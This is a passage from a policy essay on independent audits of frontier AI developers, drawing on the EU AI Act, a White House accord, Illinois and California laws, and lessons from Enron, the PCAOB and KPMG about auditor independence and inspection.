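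The EU's main advantage is that its code is backed by law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the Commission, rather than the developer as usual, chooses the evaluator. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers were due to apply from August 2026. They give the Commission a way to stop the work, but it must first learn of a problem, often from documents that the developer wrote.

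The White House accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it morally binding. He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

A company that disliked its auditor's findings could therefore change the auditor, limit its access or leave the accord, and face only embarrassment. That may be some deterrent, since the promise was very public. The commitment to a board committee could also help if independent directors, rather than the managers in charge of the next release, hire the auditor and read its report first. But the accord probably can't serve as the federal substitute that Illinois allows, because a substitute has to require audits.

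An earlier federal measure, an order Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, as AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports. Government testers, whom developers do not pay, can reach their own view of a model in that time. Thirty days is short, though, considering that METR's understanding of Anthropic's research bottlenecks was still changing after several weeks.

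### A proposal for levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of reading documents to years of unannounced inspections. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and his co-authors define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

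The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept a good deal of information without verifying it. At the fourth, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The first level is the proposed baseline for frontier developers in general, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper levels need methods that nobody has yet developed.

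This scale is useful because it tells readers how much the auditor had to take on trust. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied heavily on good faith, so it would presumably belong near the bottom. The Illinois law requires auditors to describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, but it doesn't require a comparable label, so two companies could both publish a clean audit in 2028 after very different amounts of scrutiny.

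The levels do not measure independence in the sense used here. An auditor with complete access who uses the developer's tests and shares its assumptions could earn a high level and still miss the same errors the developer missed. Deeper access helps an auditor find factual errors in the developer's work, while using different methods from the developer's helps catch errors in its reasoning.

### Objections to compulsory audits

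In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026), James and Chase Malackowski complain that Illinois has ordered audits from a profession that barely exists. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against a set of written controls but lack expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they usually test models rather than certify compliance. AI auditors have no licence, and no board disciplines those who do bad work. The Malackowskis run a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a financial interest in the profession growing, but their description of the shortage seems accurate.

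The law forbids a financial interest, and many research relationships with developers would not obviously count as one. The claim that it forbids evaluators who have such relationships therefore goes too far. A strict reading would exclude many of the people best able to do the evaluations.

A shortage also creates a risk they do not discuss. If two or three firms audit every large developer, a mistake in one firm's method will affect several developers at once, as one contractor's open environment did. The European code excuses a developer that can't find an evaluator, which is fair to the developer but leaves the model with no outside check.

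Others object that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry "premature" for this reason and warned that it would encourage audits of questionable quality. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) also opposed an earlier version of the bill. The worry is reasonable, but waiting for standards may not help much. The Malackowskis point out that Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in 1894, when electrical fires were already destroying buildings, and that standards and a profession grew from such work.

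Clear standards are also not enough to produce honest audits, since Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution despite having precise limits to apply.

Developers also worry about leaks. Each new auditor adds more people who know how to build a frontier model, and requiring developers to change auditors regularly would add more still. On-premises review is a decent answer, and METR's months inside Anthropic suggest that it is practical. The harder problem is that withholding confidential evidence can make the published report nearly useless even if nothing leaks, and most of METR's best evidence was withheld.

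The objection about false comfort deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose that 20% of developers have a serious hidden problem, that an audit finds half of these problems, and that it never raises a false alarm. Among developers that pass, the share with a hidden problem is

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

or 11%. The audit has nearly halved the risk, which is well worth having. But if customers and regulators treat a pass as proof of safety and stop looking for themselves, they may lose more than they gained. This is mutual reliance again, with a certificate to encourage it.

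The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model. Certification would then have been most valuable to the developers with the most to hide. In the version that became law, a court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case, which is about the right weight for a check that might have missed something.

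### Arthur Andersen, and who inspects the auditors

Financial auditing has had all these problems for much longer. Publicly traded American companies choose and pay the firms that audit them. One of those firms, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses from investors.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. A committee of Enron's board found that Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships at the centre of the scandal, so its audit was partly checking the results of its own advice.

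Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial information systems or provide it with several other services. A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor, and the partner in charge has to rotate after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies fund most of the board's work through a compulsory fee, so it does not rely on voluntary payments from the firms it inspects.

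The evidence that consulting had generally corrupted audits is mixed, although limiting it was an obvious reform after Enron. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees auditors earned for other work and how often they warned that a struggling company might not survive. Auditors may have feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing the consulting. Even without consulting, Andersen would have had a financial reason to keep Enron as a client, because the audit alone was worth $25 million.

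Inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. An unsupported opinion can still be correct, and inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so these rates do not show what share of all company accounts are unreliable. The trend is not a direct measure of audit quality either. The overall rate was 29% in 2020 and then rose for three years, which could reflect worse audits, stricter inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect.

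A comparison between auditors is more informative than the trend. Some countries did not let American inspectors examine local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign auditors that the inspectors could examine. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that clients might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is less conclusive than the randomised trial in Gujarat. But both studies suggest that auditors do better work when somebody else may examine it.

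Inspectors can be compromised as well. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from people who had recently left the inspectorate to join the firm. KPMG staff improved the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors saw it. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. A rule like California's, which mainly covers movement between auditor and client, would not have prevented this, because these people moved from the inspectorate to the auditor.

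The PCAOB can examine only a small share of the thousands of financial audits done each year, so it matters a great deal whether firms know which ones it will choose. Illinois, by contrast, will probably produce no more than a few dozen AI audits a year, so an inspector could re-examine at least part of every one. Neither Illinois nor California has assigned anyone to do this.
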